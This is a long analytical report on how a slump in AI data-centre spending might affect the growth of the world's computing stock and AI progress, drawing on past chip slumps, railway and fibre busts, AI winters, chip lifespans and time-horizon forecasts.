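Chip sales grew 37% in 2000 to $204 billion, according to CIOL's *Chip sales continue slide*, and then the internet boom ended. The industry's own forecasters repeatedly underestimated the fall. CIOL also reports that they had earlier expected sales to grow 22% in 2001, which would have meant about $249 billion. They later forecast $177 billion, then cut that to about $139 billion in October, as The Register (2001) reported. Sales for the year matched that last forecast and stopped falling in the fourth quarter, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales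 for 2001 global chip market*.

Annual sales next fell in 2008, by 2.8% to $248.6 billion (AFP, *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001*, 2009), and they fell another 9% in 2009. By December 2009, monthly sales were 29% higher than a year before, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010). The 2023 slump was even shorter. Sales rose again in the second half of the year, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024).

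| Slump | Chip sales, billions | Change | Change in sales of chip-making equipment | Chip sales passed the old peak in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $204 to $139 | −32% | −41% | 2004 |
| 2008–09 | $256 to $226 | −11% | −63% | 2010 |
| 2023 | $574 to $527 | −8% | −1% | 2024 |

Equipment sales fell further than chip sales in the first two slumps because a chip maker with idle machines has no reason to buy more. In 2001 equipment sales dropped from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). They fell 31% in 2008 and about 46% in 2009, to the lowest level since 1994. Equipment makers then expected sales to grow 53% in 2010, according to Circuits Assembly's *Worldwide semi gear sales to grow 53% in 2010*, but their trade association, SEMI (2011), reported growth of 148%, to $39.5 billion.

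New generations of chips kept arriving on time. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) measured how long Intel took to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%. This took an average of 2.9 years from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years in each of the next two decades, which included the slumps of 2001 and 2009. Adjusted for performance, desktop processor prices fell 42% a year from 2000 to 2004, 46% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 42% a year from 2009 to 2013.

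The yearly estimates are less steady. Prices fell about 62% between 2000 and 2001, then only 27% and 26% in the next two years. Changes in profit margins probably explain part of this. In a slump, companies with unsold chips cut their prices, so chips can get cheaper quickly without faster technical progress, and then more slowly when margins recover. Intel's production cost per transistor fell by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no break in 2001.

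*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the decline in the cost of computation did not slow until the mid-2010s. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that the company now needed about two and a half years per generation, and blamed technical difficulties. Chip sales were close to a record at the time, so a lack of money is an unlikely explanation.

Chip makers got through the slumps by protecting research, as TSMC would probably do now. Intel's revenue fell 21% in 2001, but it cut research spending only from $3.9 billion to $3.8 billion. In 2009, makers of logic chips, which include processors, reduced their equipment spending by 26%, much less than the industry as a whole. They concentrated the remaining spending on the next generation to be ready for the recovery, according to siliconindia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops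 46 Percent in 2009*.

The slumps were also short. A new generation of chips takes several years to develop, so companies had already paid for much of the progress of 2001 and 2002 before the boom ended. A two-year slump therefore can't show what would happen if investment stayed flat for a decade. The 2023 slump is an even weaker test, because it hit phones, PCs and memory while the amount of AI compute sold was growing about sixfold a year.

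AI chips would also have less protection from falling prices. When processor prices drop 42% a year, a dollar buys 1.72 times as much processing as the year before. A 32% cut in spending then still buys

0.68 × 1.72 ≈ 1.17

times as much. For AI chips, with price-performance improving 30% a year, the same cut would buy 0.68 × 1.3 ≈ 0.88 times as much, a fall of 12%.

### The Depression and the world wars

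In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil describes 110 years of smooth progress in computing per dollar, with no visible effect from the Great Depression or either world war. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, treats recessions as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, with the economy "snapping back" afterward to where it would have been without the recession.

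The early part of this record is hard to check. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could not find the sources for Kurzweil's chart or tell whether it was adjusted for inflation (*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*). Nordhaus's *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* uses separate data on machines from 1850 to 2006 and shows a sharp break around 1944. Between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell about 1% a year. It fell about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and about 47% a year after that (37% and 64% as continuously compounded rates).

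The roboticist Hans Moravec is closer to Kurzweil. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), he estimates that calculators became a thousand times faster than hand methods between 1900 and 1940, or about 19% faster each year. In Nordhaus's data, the best machines before the war were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. But Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 machines from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, so nobody can measure precisely how the Depression affected computing. If Nordhaus is roughly right, there was hardly any exponential trend for the Depression to interrupt.

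Governments spent heavily on computing during the Second World War, so progress in those years is poor evidence that computing can advance without money. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because it needed firing tables for its guns. The trend sped up once there was a rich customer with an urgent problem. IBM kept making punched-card machines through the Depression and eventually found a similar customer in the new American Social Security system, which needed them after 1935 to keep records on some 26 million workers.

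Kurzweil's chart also covers only price-performance, not how much computing people bought. The best machine of 1933 could have been better value than the best of 1929 even if almost nobody bought one.

### Networks that outlived their investors

British railways in the 1840s are the best-documented case of investors losing money on something useful. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*. Over roughly the same period the network tripled:

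| | 1844 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,240 | 6,890 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,280 | £2,220 |
| Total yearly revenue | £7.3 million | £15.3 million |

Demand doubled, but the companies had built for it to triple. Promoters had promised that a mile of new line would cost £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10% of its cost. The new lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly earned £1,000 to £1,500 a year, or 2.5% to 5% of their cost, before running costs.

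*Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows that railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. The Property Chronicle puts investment that year at £44 million, which was 7 to 10% of the British economy. Investors typically paid a small deposit on each share and owed the rest as building went on, so they could not stop paying when they changed their minds. The share-price falls of late 2026 could likewise take a year or two to slow construction, because AI companies have also signed long commitments.

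By the early 1850s railway investment had almost stopped. Parliament had approved about 8,000 miles of new line, and companies had built about 4,000. But the trains kept running, because the money already spent on track did not affect whether a train was worth operating. The major lines still made an operating profit and went on paying dividends, though smaller ones.

The country got a national network that was very useful, as Odlyzko says elsewhere, but inefficient. A later estimate that Odlyzko finds convincing is that the system had 50% more track than it needed at its peak. This capacity survived the bust, but the exponential growth did not continue. The network grew about 17% a year from 1844 to 1851, then averaged 1.6% a year until around 1920, when it reached its greatest length of about 20,000 miles.

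Telecommunications companies repeated much of this in the late 1990s. They buried far more optical fibre than anyone needed. After the crash, carriers were using about 5% of it or less, by common estimates of the time. American telecom companies cut their capital spending by more than half between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002. New investors bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million.

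Buyers of bandwidth benefited greatly from this because prices collapsed. Internet traffic kept growing until it needed much of the spare fibre. Engineers could also send more data through the same fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. Owners of old AI chips can get some extra performance from better software, but they can't replace the part that does the computing without buying a new chip.

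### Fields that lost their sponsor

The Apollo programme had only one customer, the US government, and NASA's budget fell by about two thirds after inflation between 1966 and 1975. NASA had ordered 15 Saturn V rockets, the type that took people to the Moon, and stopped production in 1968. It also cancelled the last three planned landings, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972.

Launch capability also fell. The Saturn V could lift more than 100 tonnes into low orbit, while its successor, the Space Shuttle, could lift less than 30. Around 2013, NASA engineers took apart an old Saturn V main engine to understand how it worked. The drawings had survived, but the original builders had adjusted each engine by hand and had not recorded all of their adjustments.

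Supersonic passenger flight had too few paying customers. The British and French governments funded Concorde, whose estimated development cost rose from around £150 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion. Airlines had taken options on over 70 aircraft, but most dropped them in the 1970s, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. They crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours from the mid-1970s until 2003. Since then the crossing has taken about seven hours. Aviation as a whole still improved over those decades, as ordinary flights became cheaper and safer.

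AI research has twice lost major funding. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but a few universities. In 1974 the American defence research agency DARPA, disappointed with progress in speech recognition, cancelled a $3-million-a-year contract at Carnegie Mellon University. Funding returned in the early 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. Many of these systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programming. The Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, largely collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work. DARPA cut its AI budget again soon afterwards.

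Research slowed for years after each of these "AI winters", but most of the knowledge survived in published papers. The main method for training neural networks was already well known in 1986. In 2012 a team in Toronto used it, with two graphics cards made for video games, to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that revived the field.

AI could restart so cheaply because other buyers had kept paying for better chips. For most of its history, the field was a tiny part of the market for computing, so its collapse in 1987 made no difference to Intel. But AI now accounts for nearly all of TSMC's growth. If funding collapsed again, development of the hardware needed for the next revival could stall along with the research.

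### Slow fades

Hard disks show how an exponential trend can weaken without a crash. In the 2000s the price of a gigabyte fell by more than a third each year. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk, paid about 11 cents a gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, an average fall of 15% a year. Floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011 and temporarily raised prices, but the slower trend lasted much longer than the repairs. If the price had kept falling 35% a year, a gigabyte would have cost about 0.04 cents in 2022, one thirty-fifth of what Backblaze paid.

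Hard disk makers were struggling to fit more data onto each disk while also losing customers. Shipments fell from about 650 million drives in 2010 to about 260 million in 2020 as laptops switched to flash memory. Both problems arose at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the slowdown. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier calculation for a freeze in chip spending, in which progress continues but gets slower each year. Such a slowdown is easy to miss while it is happening because disks still get cheaper every year.

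Computing has had at least one slow period. In Nordhaus's data, postwar progress was slowest in the decade from 1975, when the cost of a calculation fell only about 19% a year. Nordhaus could not establish the cause.

### Where AI data centres fit

The cases differ in who paid, how long the equipment lasted, how many customers wanted the result and whether the knowledge survived.

| Case | Who paid | Life of the equipment | Customers | Knowledge | What happened |
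|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip slumps | Chip makers | Years | Very many | Kept | No visible slowdown |
| Railways | Private shareholders | Decades | Very many | Kept | Cheap capacity, slow growth |
| Fibre | Shareholders and lenders | 25 years or more | Very many | Kept | Cheap capacity |
| Apollo | One government | Rockets flew once | One | Partly lost | Frontier went backwards |
| Concorde | Two governments | Over 25 years | Two airlines | Mostly kept | Service ended |
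| AI winters | Mostly governments | A few years | Few | Mostly kept | Research stalled |
| Hard disks | Disk makers | About 5 years | Many, then fewer | Kept | Slower progress |
| AI data centres | Mostly private companies | Chips about 5 years, buildings about 20 | Few builders, many users | Mostly kept, partly secret | Not yet known |

Having many customers seems to protect a technology more than private funding does. Private companies bought the Lisp machines, and that market still vanished within about a year. AI data centres look fairly safe by this measure, since millions of people and businesses use what they produce and no single decision could end the demand. The largest training runs are more exposed because only a handful of companies pay for them. If those companies stopped, ordinary use of AI could keep growing while the most ambitious work ended, just as ordinary air travel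 kept growing after Concorde was retired.

But the table can't establish any of this, because the projects with government funding were usually also the ones with few customers, so we can't separate the two effects. There were also other causes. For instance, Apollo had achieved its goal, and Concorde was noisy and burned a lot of fuel. Wang and Chen call comparisons between AI and earlier booms "useful but dangerous", because AI differs in its supply chain and in how companies make money from it.

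Even the most consistent result, the chip industry's record, is based on only three slumps. If each slump had a 63% chance of slowing the technology, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.37³) that none of the three did. Three good outcomes are therefore barely enough to rule out that most slumps slow the technology.

People also remember disasters better than successes. Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s, and its share prices collapsed too, but investors kept paying for construction and eventually earned more than they would have on government bonds. Odlyzko found that historians had largely neglected it. A systematic sample is better evidence than a list of famous crashes. Wang and Chen cite research using such a sample, which finds that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower the average return.

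The life of the equipment is the clearest difference between AI and the earlier networks, and it doesn't depend on statistics. Historians of technology often argue that bubbles are worthwhile because they leave useful capacity behind. For AI that would be true only briefly. Take the earlier example of $1 trillion, with 60% spent on five-year servers and 40% on twenty-year buildings and networks, and suppose all of it loses value evenly:

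| Value left | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | 30% | 20% |
| Fibre lasting 25 years | 80% | 60% |

After five years, the AI figure consists entirely of buildings, power connections and cables, which can't compute anything without new chips. They would still make a recovery cheaper and faster, because permits and grid connections take longer to get than servers. Old chips can run for more than five years, but if price-performance improved 30% a year, a new chip would by then provide the same computing for about 27% of the original price.

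In the meantime, computing could become very cheap. The rack of 72 Nvidia processors in the earlier example has to earn about $1.2 million a year to repay its owner, but costs only about $0.2 million a year to run. If the owner went bankrupt, whoever bought the rack cheaply would keep it running for any rent above $0.2 million a year. Users would get a bargain, as railway passengers did in the 1850s, but it would last a few years instead of several decades.

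## What happens to the computing stock if spending flattens, halves or stops

The world's computing stock would keep growing for years after companies stopped raising their spending, because each year's new chips add to those already in use. This report's calculations below give rough estimates of that growth, starting from the growth of 2025.

Set the stock at the end of last year at 100. It tripled during that year, so companies bought 67 of the 100 within twelve months. Suppose that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year and that nobody ever retires a chip. If s is yearly spending as a share of last year's, the stock after n years is

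stock = 100 + 66.7 × s × (1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3ⁿ)

The growth factor for each year is in brackets.

| Yearly spending | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 247 (2.47) | 573 (2.32) | 1,293 (2.26) | 6,397 (2.22) |
| Flat | 187 (1.87) | 299 (1.60) | 446 (1.49) | 884 (1.39) |
| Halved, then flat | 143 (1.43) | 200 (1.39) | 273 (1.37) | 492 (1.34) |
| Zero | 100 (1.00) | 100 (1.00) | 100 (1.00) | 100 (1.00) |

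If spending stays flat, the stock nearly doubles in the first year. Growth then slows towards 30% a year, because purchases rise only that fast and add to a much larger stock. After three years, the stock is about a third of what it would have been if spending had kept growing.

In 2025, an index value of 100 stood for about 20 million H100-equivalents. If companies bought 2.5 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2025, in line with the recent growth in sales, the year's purchases would make up 62% of the stock instead of 67%. Flat spending would then bring the stock to 181, 287 and 424 after one, two and three years, and the last figure is close to the 446 estimated with the 67% share. The definition of "flat" matters more. Spending rises during the year, so if it froze at the fourth quarter's pace, annual spending would be about 21% higher than last year's, and the stock would reach 517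 after three years instead of 446.

### How long chips last

Sceptics often assume that chips last about three years. A partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates says the hardware is worthless in as little as three years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*). Goedecke traces a popular version of the claim to an anonymous Google architect, who was probably speaking to a company that pays insiders for interviews (*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*).

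Tom's Hardware, which reported the architect's estimate, also gives better evidence from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. The processors or their memory failed 220 times in 54 days, an annual rate of about 9%. Epoch AI counts 268 failures in the same run, or one per chip every nine years. Some of the failed chips could be used again, so the average chip would last longer than nine years, unless failures become more common with age.

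The lowest measured figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* reports that Titan's graphics processors (GPUs) lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing, and its model therefore assumes that 30% of the world's compute wears out every year. At a steady rate of 0.3 a year, about 88% of Titan's GPUs would have failed within seven years. But *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyses cleaned records for 19,319 of the GPUs, counts 4,220 first failures of the two main kinds, or 22%. Operators may have removed some GPUs before they failed, which would make 22% too low, but it is hard to see how both figures could describe permanent losses.

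Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's chips lasted. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, and according to Goedecke, over 95% of the chips in the bottom section survived three years, compared with a smaller share of those higher up.

Failed machines can often be repaired. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and that the vendor had to repair much of it. At that rate, IBM would have lost 22 to 46% of its machines in a year without repairs. How long chips last in a slump would therefore depend partly on whether suppliers still sold spare parts. Even in normal times, large systems need extra capacity to cover failures, which *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates at 5 to 20%.

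Supercomputer centres usually keep their chips longer than three years. France's Jean Zay runs its GPUs almost constantly for five to six years and then moves them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) gives a typical life of five to seven years for whole supercomputers. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. The head of Amazon's cloud unit said in February 2026 that the unit had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

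The companies' statements deserve some caution, because longer hardware lives also improve their reported profits. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites a Barclays estimate that higher depreciation would cut earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta by 5 to 10%. But the supercomputer centres don't have this motive, so five years seems a fair central estimate, and it is also the average Epoch AI uses.

### When old chips stop being worth running

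An owner may also retire a chip that still works, if it earns less than it costs to run. The rack of 72 Nvidia processors in the earlier examples is worth running until its rent falls to $0.2 million a year, about a sixth of what it has to earn when new. If rents fall as fast as new chips improve, at 30% a year, that takes

ln(6) / ln(1.3) ≈ 6.8 years

A chip stays useful for 4.8 years if new chips improve 45% a year, and for nearly ten if they improve only 20%. So if a slump slowed the improvement of new chips, old ones would stay useful for longer.

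Electricity shortages can lead owners to retire working chips early. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), an essay from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, points out that a data centre with limited power can earn several times as much by giving that power to newer chips. Titan's owners shut down a working machine to make room for a better one. But owners have this reason to scrap chips only while they can afford replacements. Goedecke expects companies short of cash to keep running the chips they have for six years or longer.

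### Changing the assumptions

The next table gives the stock after three years when one assumption changes at a time. The last row combines two changes.

| Assumption | Flat spending | Halved | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 446 | 273 | 100 |
| Chips last seven years | 445 | 272 | 99 |
| Chips last five years | 435 | 262 | 89 |
| Chips last three years | 346 | 173 | 0 |
| 30% of the stock fails each year | 302 | 168 | 34 |
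| Half of price-performance growth depends on demand | 405 | 243 | 100 |
| Price-performance stops improving | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Systems become 30% cheaper at once | 594 | 347 | 100 |
| Five-year lives, and half of price-performance growth depends on demand | 394 | 232 | 89 |

Retiring old chips shrinks the stock little at first unless chips last only three years, because two thirds of the stock is less than a year old. If chips last five years and purchases stop, 89% of the stock is left after three years, 67% after four and none after five. In reality, chips fail at different ages. If lifetimes vary around five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as Epoch AI assumes, about three quarters of the stock is left after three years and a little under a third after five.

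Price-performance has a larger effect. If half of its past growth came from rising demand, as the wartime evidence suggests it might have, the stock reaches 405 after three years of flat spending, instead of 446. Even if new chips never improved again, flat spending would triple the stock in three years, because companies bought so much last year that repeating those purchases three times adds 200 to the original 100.

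In a glut, chip makers would have to accept lower profits. Chip designers' profits may be up to 60% of a large system's cost. At that share, a slump that halved those profits would cut prices by 30%, and half the budget would buy 71% as much as the full budget did at the old prices. The stock would then reach 347 after three years instead of 273. Sellers can give up their profits only once, so the lower price would raise the amount bought each year but not its growth rate.

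### Orders already placed

Spending can't stop immediately, and chips take time to install after companies have paid for them. By Epoch AI's estimates, installing all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have raised the working stock by 25 to 67%, even with no further sales.

Some customers order much further ahead. Amazon says customers have taken nearly all of its Trainium3 chips and reserved a significant share of Trainium4, about 18 months before the newer chip becomes widely available. In spring 2026, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

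If companies placed no new orders but accepted deliveries for six months at last year's rate of spending, the stock would level off at 143 instead of 100. With a year of deliveries, it would level off at 187.

Half-built sites would add less computing than one might expect, because many might never be filled with servers. In the earlier example of $1 trillion of capex, the owner of a finished building would install servers only if it expected to cover their purchase and running costs, which come to $202 billion a year, or 81% of the original requirement. Once the servers are installed, $44 billion a year is enough to keep them running. Unless servers also became much cheaper, a 50% fall in rents would therefore leave many finished buildings empty, but owners would have little reason to switch off the chips they already had.

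### Who would end up with the chips

A bankruptcy moves chips from one owner to another without changing the world's stock. Spending on used chips doesn't add to it either. If 20% of flat spending went to used chips, the stock after three years would be 377 rather than 446.

Prices for used chips have fallen steeply even during the boom. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's V100, which cost $10,000 in 2018, sold for $60 by March 2026. The A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. The paper's fitted price curves imply that after five years a V100 kept 18% of its launch price and an A100 kept 42%. If a chip lost value only because new ones offered 30% more for the money each year, it would keep 27% over the same period. The curves are rough because they rest on a few listings and there were no bulk sales in the first three or four years.

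Cheap old chips can still do modern work. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran language models on it for a year. At March 2026 prices, the cluster would cost about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new system of eight B200s. With custom software, it ran a 70-billion-parameter model at a competitive speed. But it used much more electricity for the same output, so it was cheaper overall only where electricity was cheap.

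The Princeton essay argues that buyers probably would not absorb the chips in a glut. A used chip needs a building, power, networking and skilled staff, and the companies that have these would mostly be trying to sell chips themselves. Yardeni Research has suggested that networks could link unused chips in homes, offices and universities (Fortune, 2025), but such networks can be slower than a data centre. Whole data centres would probably be easier to sell than loose chips.

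A glut has already lowered rents for AI chips once. H100s rented for about $8 an hour in 2023 and for under $2 by October 2024, according to Cheah in *$2 H100s*. Willison (2024) lists the causes as companies reselling computing they had reserved, customers adapting free models instead of training their own, and fewer start-ups building new models. AI spending was growing quickly at the time, so one kind of chip can be oversupplied without a general slump.

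In December 2025 the Princeton essay put the H100's rent at $2.10 an hour and argued that this barely covered running costs. That seems too pessimistic, since the newer type of chip in the rack example costs about 32 cents an hour to run. Rents also soon recovered. SemiAnalysis reports that one-year contract prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers renewed at rates agreed two or three years earlier. By mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

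A general slump could push rents much lower. If owners kept their chips running for anything above 32 cents an hour, the rent for an H100 could fall by almost nine tenths from its October level before owners withdrew many of them. They would withdraw the oldest chips first. Sarı found that the median advertised rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

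There was no clear sign of a glut in late November 2026, despite the fall in share prices. In the week to 28 November, rental prices rose for the H100, H200 and B200 GPUs and fell only for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Companies with cash would be the most likely buyers. If the five hyperscalers bought half of the AI compute they did not own at the end of 2025, their share would rise from 71% to about 86%. Most of the compute they bought would probably stay in the United States, where 72% of AI compute has ended up since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

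Chips can also change users without being sold. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. In a slump, laboratories with paying customers could rent capacity from those that had run out of money.

A laboratory that could not raise money would also have to give more of its chips to paying users, because training costs money long before it earns any. If the laboratory started with a fixed stock of chips split equally between training and serving users, and the computing its users needed grew 30% a year, it would have no chips left for training after about two years and eight months. More efficient software would delay this.

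AI developers already tend to stop using chips in the largest training runs before the chips wear out. Epoch AI puts the median time from release to last use in training a frontier model at 3.9 years for the V100 and later designs. But the newest chips don't have to go to training first. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still be the best value for training, while Nvidia's newest rack-sized systems are better for running some large models.

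### Restarting

Suppose companies bought nothing for three years and returned to their old level of spending in the fourth. If chip makers had kept improving their designs by 30% a year, that year's money would buy

66.7 × 1.3⁴ ≈ 190

Ignoring retirements, the stock would jump from 100 to 290 in one year. It would have been 636 if spending had stayed flat throughout, because companies would have bought another 346 during the three-year stop. If chips last five years, those chips would have been retired by the eighth year, so from then on the stock would be the same as if spending had never stopped.

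A pause in chip design would do more lasting damage. If chips did not improve during the three years, the same money would buy only 87 in the fourth year, and every later purchase would be 2.2 times smaller than without the pause. If chips improved 14% a year without any help from demand, it would buy 113 in the fourth year.

The first part of a restart would be quick, because owners could switch on idle chips within days and rising rents would give them a reason to. Next, companies could install new hardware in empty buildings that already have power connections. In May 2025, CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware, but by the end of that year it took only weeks.

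Factories would take much longer. If chip makers had closed half of their production lines and needed two years to replace them, the stock would reach 195 in the first year of the restart and 319 in the second, instead of 290 and 538. Existing buildings would save time, but a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years.

Buyers would also compete for whatever the remaining production lines could make. In early 2026, when demand outran supply, contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and that some data-centre companies delayed or abandoned projects as a result. After a long stop, the old budget might buy much less than the calculation suggests.

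The skills most at risk are probably those with few uses outside AI, such as building rack-sized systems and stacking fast memory for AI processors. Engineers who run leading-edge fabs could keep working on phone and PC chips, as long as those customers still paid for new processes. A supplier that lost its specialists would have to train new ones and fix early production faults again, even if it kept all its drawings and machines.

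## What slower computing growth would do to AI progress

If spending on chips stayed flat, AI developers would still have almost twice as much compute after a year, so they could keep training better models. How much the models would improve depends on how closely AI's abilities have followed compute, and on whether AI systems can take over research that has so far needed more compute every year.

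### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Forecasters often measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on over a hundred software tasks and pays professionals to attempt most of them. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

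GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

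### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the first trend if the second one slowed. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by an algorithmic factor, A:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore has the same effect as doubling the training compute. In the second equation, algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which take experimental compute, E:

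yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder improvements become to find as the algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, the two equations combine into

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

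where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Because the time horizon and compute both grew steadily, γ must have been roughly constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are continuous growth rates, so half of fourfold a year is twofold. A doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

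Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute (0.454 × (1 + 0.95)).

Two steady exponential trends are always proportional to each other, whatever causes them. The experience curve posed the same difficulty. The researchers therefore needed a case in which compute varied and algorithms did not. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families, each with several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line within each family, with the same slope for both.

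The 30 data points covered different models and benchmarks. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because all the Llama models learned from the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, the R² rose to 0.949. With the slope of 0.454, ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

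This moderately supports the first equation. The evidence comes from two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The test does not cover the second equation, in which experiments drive algorithmic progress.

The proportional rule also describes steady growth, not the first years after a halt. If experimental compute stopped growing altogether, the second equation would give algorithmic progress, after t years, of

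g / (1 + β × g × t)

which has the same form as the earlier formula for a frozen chip research budget. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, so g is 1.27. Taking β as 1 for illustration, and holding training compute constant too, algorithms would improve 7-fold over the next five years instead of 560-fold. The time horizon would grow about 2.5-fold, compared with 380-fold on the old trend.

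### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

For a less extreme case, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the compute each dollar buys would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 OpenAI's compute would keep growing at its 2029–30 rate. In this scenario, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

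On this path, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. It reaches 80% reliability on these tasks seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period. If the growth rate falls to a quarter, for example, a milestone due one year after the slowdown comes three years late, and one due two years after it comes six years late.

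The delays get longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may suggest. Allowing γ to fall as compute grows increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

### What newer measurements change

Those dates are already outdated. In January 2026 METR (2026) added longer tasks to its tests and found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, rather than every 109 days as the earlier tests had suggested. The same month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of that prediction, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long.

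METR introduced a harder set of tasks in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Getting from GPT-5's level to a working week took about fifteen months, but would have taken two years or more at the older rate.

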